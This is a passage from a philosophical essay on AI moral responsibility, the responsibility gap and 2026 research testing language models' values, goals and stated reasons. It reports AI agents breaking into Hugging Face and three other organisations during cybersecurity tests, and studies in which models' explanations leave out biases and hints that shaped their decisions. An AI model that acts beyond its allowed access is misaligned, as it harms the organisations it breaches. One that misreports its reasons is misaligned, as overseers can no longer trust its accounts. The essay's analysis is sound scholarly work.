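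The responsive robot's choices form the pattern that Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires, but they do not prove that it understands anything. It may have learned only that nurses give high ratings when it goes to whoever says the word "chest". Engineers could check this by testing the robot with a patient who is gasping and cannot speak, or with one who mentions a chest of drawers. Researchers have begun to test the moral reasoning of present language models in similar ways. The more unfamiliar cases a robot handles well, the harder it is to explain its success by a crude substitute for the real reason. Anyone who still denies that the robot understands then has to explain what is missing.

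### Resentment and management

One answer is that the robot's choices do not express any attitude towards the patients. P. F. Strawson made such attitudes central to responsibility in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. If a stranger treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether or not it was an accident, but you will normally resent it only if the stranger meant it or did not care. We resent people's ill will or indifference, and we are grateful for their good will.

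People give up resentment in two kinds of situation, which roughly match Wallace's excuses and exemptions. Teaching notes from the Open University explain that we sometimes excuse the action, for example because the stranger tripped, and sometimes the agent, for example because she is a child or an addict. We tend to take the objective attitude towards children and addicts, as Wolf does towards her robot. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as seeing them as people who need treatment or management. P. F. Strawson remarked that you can fight or even negotiate with someone you see this way, but you cannot really quarrel or reason with him.

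P. F. Strawson used this contrast to argue that determinism does not threaten responsibility. Determinism would not mean that everybody is a child or mentally ill, so it gives us no reason to manage everybody. By the same reasoning, the fact that a robot runs a program is not enough to rule out resentment. One has to show that it lacks some ability that responsible people have. The Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi essay on Wolf's robot similarly grants that present machines are not agents if the objective attitude is the rational one to take towards them, but adds that this doesn't show that no machine could be one.

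Suppose the care robot promised Boris that he would be next and then went to Anna, who only wanted to chat. If a sensor missed his call, the robot has an excuse, like the stranger who tripped. Boris would have real grounds for resentment only if the choice showed how little he mattered to the robot. A robot that registered his call, remembered the promise and gave almost no weight to his waiting would come closer to giving him those grounds. But if the hospital had typed in that weight, he should resent the hospital.

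The robot would also have to understand the complaint. When Boris says "You promised", he wants it to see that it let him down, and an apology would mean little if the robot had merely learned that apologies stop complaints. Gogoshin cites a stricter requirement from the philosopher Coleen Macnamara, who thinks responding properly to blame means feeling guilt and expressing it by making amends. The robot can easily bring Boris an extra blanket to make amends, but whether it could feel guilt depends on whether it could feel anything, so Macnamara's view again raises the disputed question of consciousness.

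A robot might still be responsible in a weaker sense. Gogoshin describes Daniel Tigard's view that responsibility has several forms, each depending on a different ability. A robot that could give and defend its reasons for going to Anna first might be answerable for that judgement, even if it lacked the regard for others that another form of responsibility requires.

People get angry with printers as well as robots, so their anger does not settle whether a robot can be held responsible. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) summarises a survey whose respondents wanted to punish automated agents for wrongdoing but thought it impracticable to punish a machine without conscious experience.

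### Rule-abiding robots

Gogoshin thinks that philosophers ask more of robots than people ask of one another. Like P. F. Strawson, she starts from the ways in which people actually praise and blame, and argues roughly as follows:

1. People cannot observe one another's reasons for acting, only their behaviour.
2. So praise and blame mostly respond to behaviour. They train people to follow moral rules by making it pleasant to keep them and unpleasant to break them.
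3. The ability that praise and blame detect and develop is therefore the ability to behave reliably in line with moral norms.
4. A robot with that ability meets the same standard, so it is morally responsible.
5. If being responsible is enough for membership of the moral community, the robot is a member.

Gogoshin describes a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, and he may keep his next promise to avoid feeling it again. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not anybody resented it. She infers that blame directly changes only what people do, and cannot by itself make them more sensitive to moral reasons.

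She does not claim that a rule-abiding robot acts for moral reasons. She calls the ability to do so moral autonomy, and thinks that many human members of the moral community lack it too. She does not want robots to have it, because autonomous robots might pursue their own flourishing at our expense. She leaves open whether engineers can build a robot that reliably follows moral norms, although she finds the record of self-driving cars encouraging.

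The weak point is the inference to step 3. People judge motives through behaviour because they have no better evidence, just as a doctor reads a thermometer to look for an infection. If the man had missed the move because he was driving a neighbour to hospital, he would still have failed to turn up, but his friend's resentment would probably disappear. Gogoshin replies that people ask about motives mainly after something has gone wrong, and that the answers are often rationalisations. This suggests that people are bad at judging motives, not that they judge only behaviour.

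Oddly, her standard also seems to excuse habitual wrongdoers. She says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, so someone who cheats now and then would be responsible for it, but someone who cheats at every opportunity would not.

Gogoshin concedes that blaming robots could create a "blame vacuum", in which a victim gets no remorse and has nobody to forgive. She points out that victims are often in this position already, for example when the wrongdoer has an addiction or a mental disorder. She proposes institutions that would support these victims and help make amends on the wrongdoer's behalf, and thinks they could do the same when the wrongdoer is a robot. Such institutions might help Boris, but we already partly excuse most of the people she compares robots with, so the comparison does little to show that a robot is fully responsible.

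### Children and psychopaths

Young children often know a rule without understanding it. A four-year-old may tell her brother that hitting is not allowed and then bite him, without understanding that both are wrong for the same reason. Her parents will scold her mainly to train her. As Gogoshin says, parents start with rewards and sanctions and are supposed to explain the reasons later, when the child can follow them.

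Moral understanding develops gradually. Coates and Swenson compare Alexandra, who is 14, with Davis, who is 37. Each has robbed a convenience store, and each would have left it alone if they had noticed security cameras. Davis still seems more to blame. Coates and Swenson argue that Alexandra is less receptive to moral reasons, because it takes years of experience to appreciate how much different moral reasons matter. A language-model agent would be a strange case by this standard, because it might have learned from a vast amount of text to list more moral considerations than Davis could, yet still be much worse than he is at noticing which of them apply in a situation like his.

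Véliz uses the intelligent psychopath as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence is enough for moral agency. The psychopath knows the rules but seems to have no concern for the people they protect. This is an extreme case, since people with the diagnosis differ from one another and psychologists disagree about how well they distinguish moral rules from conventions such as dress codes. Whether the psychopath is receptive to moral reasons depends on what recognising a reason involves. If it is enough to know that other people count pain as a reason to stop, he recognises the reason and is responsible. If he has to see pain as a reason for him to stop, he does not recognise it, and perhaps he should be managed rather than blamed.

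The stricter reading, on which knowing the rules is not enough, seems better. An anthropologist can learn exactly which foods a religion forbids without thinking that she has any reason to avoid them. She knows the rules as facts about other people, and the psychopath knows morality in much the same way.

This view does not imply that a robot needs feelings to be responsible, because seeing something as a reason might consist in giving it weight in one's decisions. The responsive care robot gives weight to Boris's chest pain even when nobody is watching, as a decent nurse would and the psychopath would not. But an engineer might be able to make the robot care about green blankets instead by changing one setting, and it would carry on as if nothing had happened. A nurse's concern for pain is connected with much else that she believes and wants, and she would object if somebody tried to remove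 it. A robot whose values were connected in this way, and which could defend them when challenged, would be much harder to dismiss as a mere follower of rules.

The stricter reading could excuse too many people. Coates and Swenson discuss the objection that some racists seem unaware that they have moral reasons to treat everyone equally, yet racists are the kind of people we resent. One possible reply is that most racists recognise unfairness when someone treats their own family badly, so they have the ability but fail to use it. This reply does not apply to the extreme psychopath, who never sees another person's interests as a reason, or to the robot whose scoring ignores promises.

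### Moral agents without responsibility

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and Jeff Sanders, a computer scientist, argued in a 2004 paper that a machine can be a moral agent without any of this understanding. Gogoshin notes that since then a growing number of writers have separated moral agency from moral responsibility. Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other.
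- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an immediate outside cause.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders count a machine as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and its actions can cause moral good or harm. An apple-sorting machine is interactive at most. A chess program is also autonomous, because it changes its own state while it calculates, but an ordinary one is not adaptable, because it plays by the same rules after a defeat as before. A robot that learns from experience meets all three criteria, so it is a moral agent if its choices can help or hurt someone. Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on how much detail the observer considers. To an engineer who looks at the code, the learning robot is not adaptable, because it follows the same learning rule throughout.

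They call such machines accountable but not responsible. By this they mean that people can identify a machine as the source of some harm and may censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, but that it does not deserve blame as a person might.

An obvious objection is that this leaves the word "moral" with little meaning. A rat is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and it can spread disease, but hardly anyone would call it a moral agent. Müller (2020) warns in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that weak versions of machine ethics may reduce "having an ethics" to something that would not normally be enough, such as behaviour without reflection. He also describes James Moor's scale of ethical agents, which runs from machines that merely have ethical effects, such as robot jockeys, to full ethical agents, such as average adults, who can make moral judgements and justify them.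 Floridi and Sanders apply the term "moral agent" to systems at very different points on that scale.

They reply that the critics confuse what caused the good or harm with who deserves praise or blame for it. They give the example of a search-and-rescue dog, which is only playing a game when it finds a missing person and is not morally responsible for the rescue. But the dog has a leading role in a situation that matters morally, and they see nothing wrong with calling it a moral agent. They think people who insist on responsibility will keep looking for a human culprit even when a system does something nobody could have foreseen.

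The distinction is useful, but the example does not justify the label. Moral agents in the usual sense have duties, and although the dog found the missing person, it would not have violated a duty by wandering off to chase a rabbit. "Accountable" is also too strong a word. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that anything we hold to account has to respond to rewards and penalties. Deleting a program may protect people, but it is a penalty only if the prospect of deletion could affect what the program does.

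P. F. Strawson would probably describe modifying, disconnecting and deleting a machine as ways of managing it. If the care robot leaves Boris alone with chest pain, Floridi and Sanders's account gives the hospital a reason to take the robot out of service and find out what went wrong, but it doesn't give Boris anyone to resent unless someone who built, bought or supervised the robot was careless.

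## The view that responsibility should stay with people

Several philosophers and computer scientists think that the people who make and use machines should answer for what those machines do, however capable they become. The main objection is that nobody controls some machines closely enough to deserve blame for their actions. If such a machine hurts someone and it seems that no person can fairly be blamed, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

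### Machines as part of human action

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, compares computers with a standard account of action, which has five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states such as beliefs and desires, including what she calls an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
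5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks that computers meet the last four conditions. A program that turns off a life-support machine, for example, does something because of its internal states, and it harms a patient. But she holds that computers have no mental states, and in particular no intending to act. She imagines John and Jack, who both have a gun within reach, believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, and want to stop her. Only John shoots, because only he forms an intending to act, which Johnson traces to his freedom.

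She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some computers may not be deterministic either, but she replies that we cannot know whether their indeterminism resembles ours in the way that matters. Her reply gives a reason to doubt whether computers can be moral agents, but it hardly supports her conclusion that they never can be.

Johnson's other argument does not depend on freedom. A designer builds a machine to respond in certain ways, and a user uses it for some purpose, so its behavior is always connected to what people intended. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a war. No one had to operate the mine, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it wanted to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it went off. Johnson therefore calls machines moral entities, unlike sticks and stones, although she denies that they are moral agents.

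Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that breaks into computers and learns to do it better. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it is doing, but she thinks this means only that they are "engaging in risky behavior". Both of her examples are fairly easy cases, because somebody intended roughly the kind of harm that occurred. A care robot that hurts a patient is a harder case, since everyone involved meant it to help.

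### The incentive to shift blame

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Robots should be slaves*, argues that nobody should call robots persons or give them legal or moral responsibility. People own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. Bryson says that by "slaves" she means servants you own, not people you own. She also says it would be wrong to build robots to which we owed personhood. Proving that engineers could build a responsible robot would therefore not refute her, because she would say they shouldn't build it.

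On Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?*, Bryson warned that freeing designers from liability for their machines would create moral hazards. A moral hazard arises when one party can take a risk and leave others to bear the losses. Suppose £2 million of extra testing would prevent £5 million of injuries. A company that has to pay for the injuries saves £3 million by doing the tests. If the robot is the only responsible party and owns nothing, the company saves £2 million by skipping the tests, and the victims bear the £5 million loss.

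A forum post, *Legal personhood tort liability part 1*, also argues that if courts granted more personhood to more capable models, developers could shield themselves better from claims by releasing models that could do more damage. In *Of, For, and By the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant conclude that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable outweighs any moral interests that legal personhood for AI might protect.

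The same thing can happen inside an organisation without any change in the law. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between an AI system and the office that uses it. They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions and can be avoided when using AI. A government office can keep clear human lines of accountability and make sure staff can check whether the system works. If nobody can explain to a claimant why the computer refused her benefit, the office chose a system that allows this.

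Incentives are a strong argument against moving responsibility from people to machines, but a weaker one against letting machines share it, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity. Two burglars can both be fully to blame for one burglary, and a robot could be to blame without its manufacturer being any less to blame. The argument also does not show that anyone deserves blame. It might be good policy to make a company pay for a harm it could not have prevented, simply because companies that expect to pay will be more careful.

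### Robots that work for somebody

Sven Nyholm, whose view of AI systems as collaborators List rejected, argues that the people involved really are responsible. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he accepts that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues a destination, represents its surroundings, follows the traffic rules and defers to someone who can stop it. But it cannot discuss its reasons or defend them against criticism, which he requires of a responsible agent.

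Nyholm compares the car with a small child. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and checks her work, they are gardening together, even if she does most of it. Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun, but the robbery is the adult's idea and he supervises it, so we would blame the adult. Nyholm thinks robots are in the child's position, since people give them their goals and can step in.

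A language-model agent can discuss its reasons in a way, so it differs less clearly from responsible agents than a car does. Nyholm's main point still holds, because it is about who gives the orders. Even when an adult employee can defend her decisions, her manager may still have to answer for what he told her to do.

It can be hard to decide which person is responsible. Nyholm describes two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility." In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla expressed sympathy but said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests asking who is supervising the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch how it behaves, and who understands at least roughly how it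 works. Ownership and people's roles matter too. If the passenger chooses the destination and the manufacturer keeps updating the way the car drives, the answers point to both of them, and Nyholm leaves open how to divide the responsibility.

These questions have to be about what people can actually do. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that crashes will be too rare for us to expect passengers to stay alert enough to prevent them. If they are right, a company that names the passenger as supervisor may be shifting blame much as Bryson fears, but to a customer instead of a robot.

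### Why nobody may control a learning machine

Nyholm's account works only if somebody is in control. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that often nobody is in control of machines that learn.

He starts from the way we deal with ordinary products. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions, which for a candle everyone already knows, tell the user what to expect and so give him control. Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

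1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns on the job keeps changing the rules by which it acts, depending on what happens to it.
3. So its makers cannot predict what it will do in a given situation. They cannot remove every error in advance either, because it learns by trial and error.
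4. Its operators cannot predict this either, and they often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
5. So some of its actions are ones for which it would be unjust to blame the makers or the operators.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. In another example, a robotic pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias thinks we need such machines for tasks too complicated for fixed programs, so instead of banning them, we have to find a way for morality and law to deal with the gap.

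Matthias traces a gradual loss of control by programmers. A programmer who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. If she trains a neural network instead, she gets a large table of numbers that she cannot read, and has to test the network to find out what it has learned. If the network keeps learning after delivery, even those test results are no longer reliable. This description largely fits the robot whose experience lowered B's score to 0.58, except that its makers could read the two scores.

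### Sparrow's weapon

Matthias's lift costs somebody a meeting. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks about a war crime. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial, and Sparrow looks for someone to try instead:

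1. It is permissible to fight with a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the army of the risk, or if the weapon has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer cannot, if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The weapon cannot, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
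5. So nobody can, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends step 1 by saying that we treat enemies like vermin if we kill them and nobody accepts responsibility. He says their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

For step 2, Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after leaving home. Step 3 is more surprising, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. He accepts that an army could avoid the problem for a while by requiring a person to approve each attack. He expects armies to drop the requirement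 as battles become too fast for human decisions and enemies learn to cut the radio link.

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a weapon can be independent enough to excuse its commander and still not be responsible itself. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they don't understand enough about what they are doing to deserve punishment. When they kill civilians, he says, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

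That last verdict seems wrong. Most people would blame the adults who recruited and armed the children, and would think it worse that the adults could not control them. Nyholm's bank robber is to blame while he supervises the child, and he would still be to blame if he handed over the gun and went home. If lack of control does not excuse these adults, Sparrow needs to explain why it should excuse an officer who launches a weapon knowing it will pick its own targets.

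### Choosing to run the risk

People may be responsible for deploying a machine even if they could not predict what it would do. Nyholm gives the example of dangerous equipment controlled by a randomising algorithm. If you know that the equipment is dangerous and unpredictable and use it anyway, you can be responsible for the harm it does. Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling lifts that learn without a proper warning.

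Suppose a company's delivery robots make a million trips a year and injure a pedestrian once in every 50,000 trips. The company can expect about 20 injuries a year, though nobody can say on which trips. That rough estimate is enough for the company to decide responsibly whether the deliveries are worth the harm. Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors, but the decision does not require a guarantee. A driver who habitually runs red lights is likewise responsible for a crash, even though he couldn't predict which light would lead to it.

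This reply may not work if the robots replaced vans that used to injure 60 people a year. In that case the company probably made a good decision, and there may be nobody to blame for the 20 injuries. But blameless harm is not new. Matthias himself describes a technician who is steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Some of what he calls a gap may be ordinary accidents like this one.

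Sparrow would object that the soldiers in his example did not die by accident, since the weapon decided to kill them. That makes their deaths more disturbing, but it creates a new gap in responsibility only if the officers took every reasonable precaution. It is hard to see how sending a weapon that might decide to kill prisoners could meet that standard, at least once the army knows about the risk.

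Other critics reject Sparrow's search for a single culprit. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to determine who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. This approach fits Sparrow's case better than a choice between one programmer and one officer, because many people would have tested the weapon, approved it and set limits on its use. The risk is that each of them can say the others made the decisions that mattered. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Nyholm, more cautiously, accepts that there could be a real gap if people completely lost control of a machine and could not stop it. He argues only that this is not true of the cars and military robots he discusses.

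### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest another way to close the gap, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", voluntarily accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the robots do.

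Someone who guarantees a friend's loan makes a similar commitment. If the friend stops paying, the guarantor owes the money, even though it was the friend who broke a promise to the bank. Similarly, a general who had signed for the robots would have to explain their actions, make amends and perhaps resign. It doesn't follow that he did what they did or deserves a murderer's punishment. The signature may be most useful before anything goes wrong, because a general who expects to answer for a weapon has a strong reason to refuse one he doesn't trust.

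Helping the victims doesn't require blaming anyone. Nyholm reports that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose a compulsory insurance or a tax for everyone who uses a self-driving car. All users impose the same sort of risk on other people, and only bad luck determines whose cars hit someone. If 200,000 owners had ten serious crashes a year between them, each costing £500,000, an annual charge of £25 per owner would cover the total of £5 million. However, a flat charge gives manufacturers little reason to build safer cars.

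The philosopher John Danaher thinks that many victims would want more than money. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), he treats Sparrow's argument as the classic statement of the responsibility gap. He also describes what he calls a retribution gap, which Nyholm summarises. When an agent harms someone, people generally want to find an individual to punish. A robot is not a fit target for punishment, and there may be no person fully responsible for what it did. In that case, people would still want to punish somebody even though nobody would deserve it.

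The survey mentioned earlier suggests that people do want to punish automated agents, though its respondents thought it impracticable. But wanting to punish something does not entitle anyone to see it punished. People sometimes want to punish someone after a flood, and the right response is to explain what happened and repair the damage. The more serious danger is that they will punish whoever is easiest to find, such as the nurse on duty when the care robot ignored Boris, rather than the managers who bought it.

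### The break-in at Hugging Face

A large-scale case of this kind occurred in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had been attacked a few days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had likely carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their cybersecurity abilities.

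Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI. OpenAI accepted that its agents were probably the cause, and it later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Accepting this did not amount to admitting fault, but OpenAI did not offer the agents' independence as a reason to investigate someone other than the company. It contained the agents, treating them as a hazard rather than as wrongdoers.

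The answer to most of Nyholm's questions is OpenAI. It started the agents, gave them their task and was in the best position to watch and stop them. But it identified them as the likely attackers only a week after the attack, so its ability to stop them was of little use at the time. Matthias warned in 2004 that the creator of an autonomous agent might not learn about a fault until much later, and took this as a reason to excuse the creator. If closer monitoring was possible, the delay can equally be a reason to criticize the creator. Whether OpenAI deserves blame therefore depends on what it should have expected and which precautions were reasonable before July.

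Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). This explanation also traces the breaches to people, because those who set up the tests made the mistake. After two such disclosures in one month, a developer whose agents break into somebody's computers during a test can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

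## How present AI systems measure up

OpenAI treated the agents that probably broke into Hugging Face as a hazard to contain. That makes sense if the agents lacked the capacities that would make them answerable, and researchers can now test language models for several of those capacities. Most of the useful results date from 2026, and most concern models smaller or older than the most capable ones of October 2026, so newer systems may pass tests that these models failed.

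### Stable goals

An engineer can read the scores of 0.62 and 0.58 in the robot's memory. A language model keeps no such list, so researchers infer its scores from its choices. They describe two outcomes, ask the model which it prefers, and repeat this with many pairs. They then look for one set of scores that would reproduce the answers. In a common method, each outcome gets an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model picks x over y is

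P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If x scores 1.0, y scores 0.5 and the square root comes to 1, the model should pick x about 69% of the time.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) applied this approach to 23 models and found that a single set of scores described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. It concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supported the basic finding. It repeated the exercise with seven newer models, and the fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so these models do not choose at random.

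But a set of scores can fit many of a model's choices without amounting to a set of values. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with the same 30 other outcomes. For example, if each version of a medicine relieves a disease more completely than the last, a model that picks the fourth version over a new public library should also pick the fifth.

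Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences contained no reversal. This share ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. When the models compared two steps from the same sequence directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could therefore identify the better medicine but fail to apply that judgment in their other choices.

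The test is strict, since one small dip makes a whole sequence fail, and people would presumably not score 100% either. On looser measures, the models' choices tended to follow the ladders. The result still counts against the claim that larger models are more coherent, because GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2% but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

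A model's preferences also change with the task it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking the questions either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes barely changed. Saving lives, for example, stayed above receiving money. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another was typically 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when asked the question on its own.

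This may be less damning than it looks, because a person might take different positions in a school essay and a Reddit post on the same subject without having changed her mind. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the reader wanted.

Other changes are harder to excuse because they come from details that should not matter. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how far their values moved. Listing the same answers in reverse order usually reversed the measured movement. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' political answers in several languages. On the official questionnaire, one of five models gave reliably lower economic scores in Spanish than in English, but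 on a paraphrased version, four did. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models were coherent about economic content but were also affected by irrelevant features of the question. Present models therefore seem to have goals that are stable only in broad terms.

### Whether the goals make a difference

List's condition of causal control requires an agent's goals to make the difference to what it does, so a pattern in its answers is not enough. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking models to write an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation for a competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. Other models then judged the two entries without knowing which was which.

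The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance, so the models' measured preferences made no visible difference to their effort. The models could do better, since an instruction stressing how important it was to do well produced the better entry in 76.8% of comparisons. The promised outcome also had some effect, since the entry lost to one with no sponsor about 60% of the time when winning would fund something generally harmful.

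The result suggests that a model's choices from a list are poor evidence of what it will work for. A person might also write equally well for a charity she loves and one she merely likes. But the models consistently rejected some of the low-ranked outcomes in favour of others, and many people would put less effort into outcomes they had rejected in this way.

Researchers can also look for a goal inside the model and change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if pushing the model's internal activity in a certain direction consistently changes its behaviour, this is evidence that whatever the direction represents helps cause the behaviour.

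Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks. They worked out a score for each task and found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the scores. They then pushed the activity for one task up along this direction and for the other task down. The model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which way they pushed. Pushing by the same amount in a random direction had no effect.

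In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues looked for intentions in a model that writes computer code. Its instructions listed several steps, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. Shortly before the model began a step, a small group of its components carried a signal for that step. When the researchers copied the signal into an unrelated program in another programming language, the model carried out at least part of the same step there, using different code, in up to 96% of cases. The model had evidently represented the task itself and not just the next few characters.

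Other results are less encouraging. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid. The model's internal states contained a rough map showing its own position and the goal, but altering those states did not reliably change where it went.

There is also some doubt about what a successful push shows. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that the artificial pushes it tested were much larger than the model's natural changes. In the model Qwen, the direction that supposedly represented a task had an effect of 0.544, while three directions taken from elsewhere had effects of 0.612 to 0.665 and a random direction had an effect of only 0.175. So a comparison with a random push, like the one made with Gemma, does not by itself show that only the preference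 direction would have worked.

The coding experiment comes closest to meeting List's condition, because the copied signal produced a specific and fitting action. But its evidence covers only short steps that someone else had set. Nobody has shown in this way that a model's broader values control what it does over a long task.

### Stated reasons

A language-model agent can explain why it chose an option, but the explanation is useful only if it matches what happened. To check, researchers give a model two versions of a case that differ in one respect, such as the name on a job application. If the decision changes but the name never appears in the model's reasoning, the reasoning has left out a real cause.

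*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automated this method and applied it to seven models and three kinds of decision. Gender, race, fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing affected decisions without appearing in the models' reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the correct answer. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of cases. Training does not easily fix this. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on examples could identify which factors had influenced them, yet struggled to mention those factors when asked to explain a decision.

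Experiments give mixed evidence that models have a kind of self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

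Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the stronger claims about introspection go too far. Researchers at Anthropic had inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and found that the model could sometimes detect that something had happened. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which an ordinary prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone directly altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering anyway, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The models seem to have detected something unusual without being able to distinguish whether it came from the prompt or from tampering.

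Responsibility may not require such direct self-inspection. Singh and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and the models later reported those weights accurately. The models may have relied on stored knowledge about themselves rather than live monitoring, but a woman who knows she is always stingy with waiters can answer for it without observing what happens in her brain.

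People also often invent explanations for what they did without realizing it, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. Yet nobody excuses a biased manager because he sincerely believes he ignored the applicant's race. So a false explanation does not exempt a model from responsibility. It does make arguing with the model about blame less useful, because refuting the reason it gives may not affect the real one.

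### Moral reasoning or moral talk

Many benchmarks give a model a short moral problem and compare its verdict with people's. The model's training text is so large that it may include a very similar problem along with the usual verdict, in which case a right answer is weak evidence of understanding. A better method is to change one detail at a time, as in the test of the three care robots.

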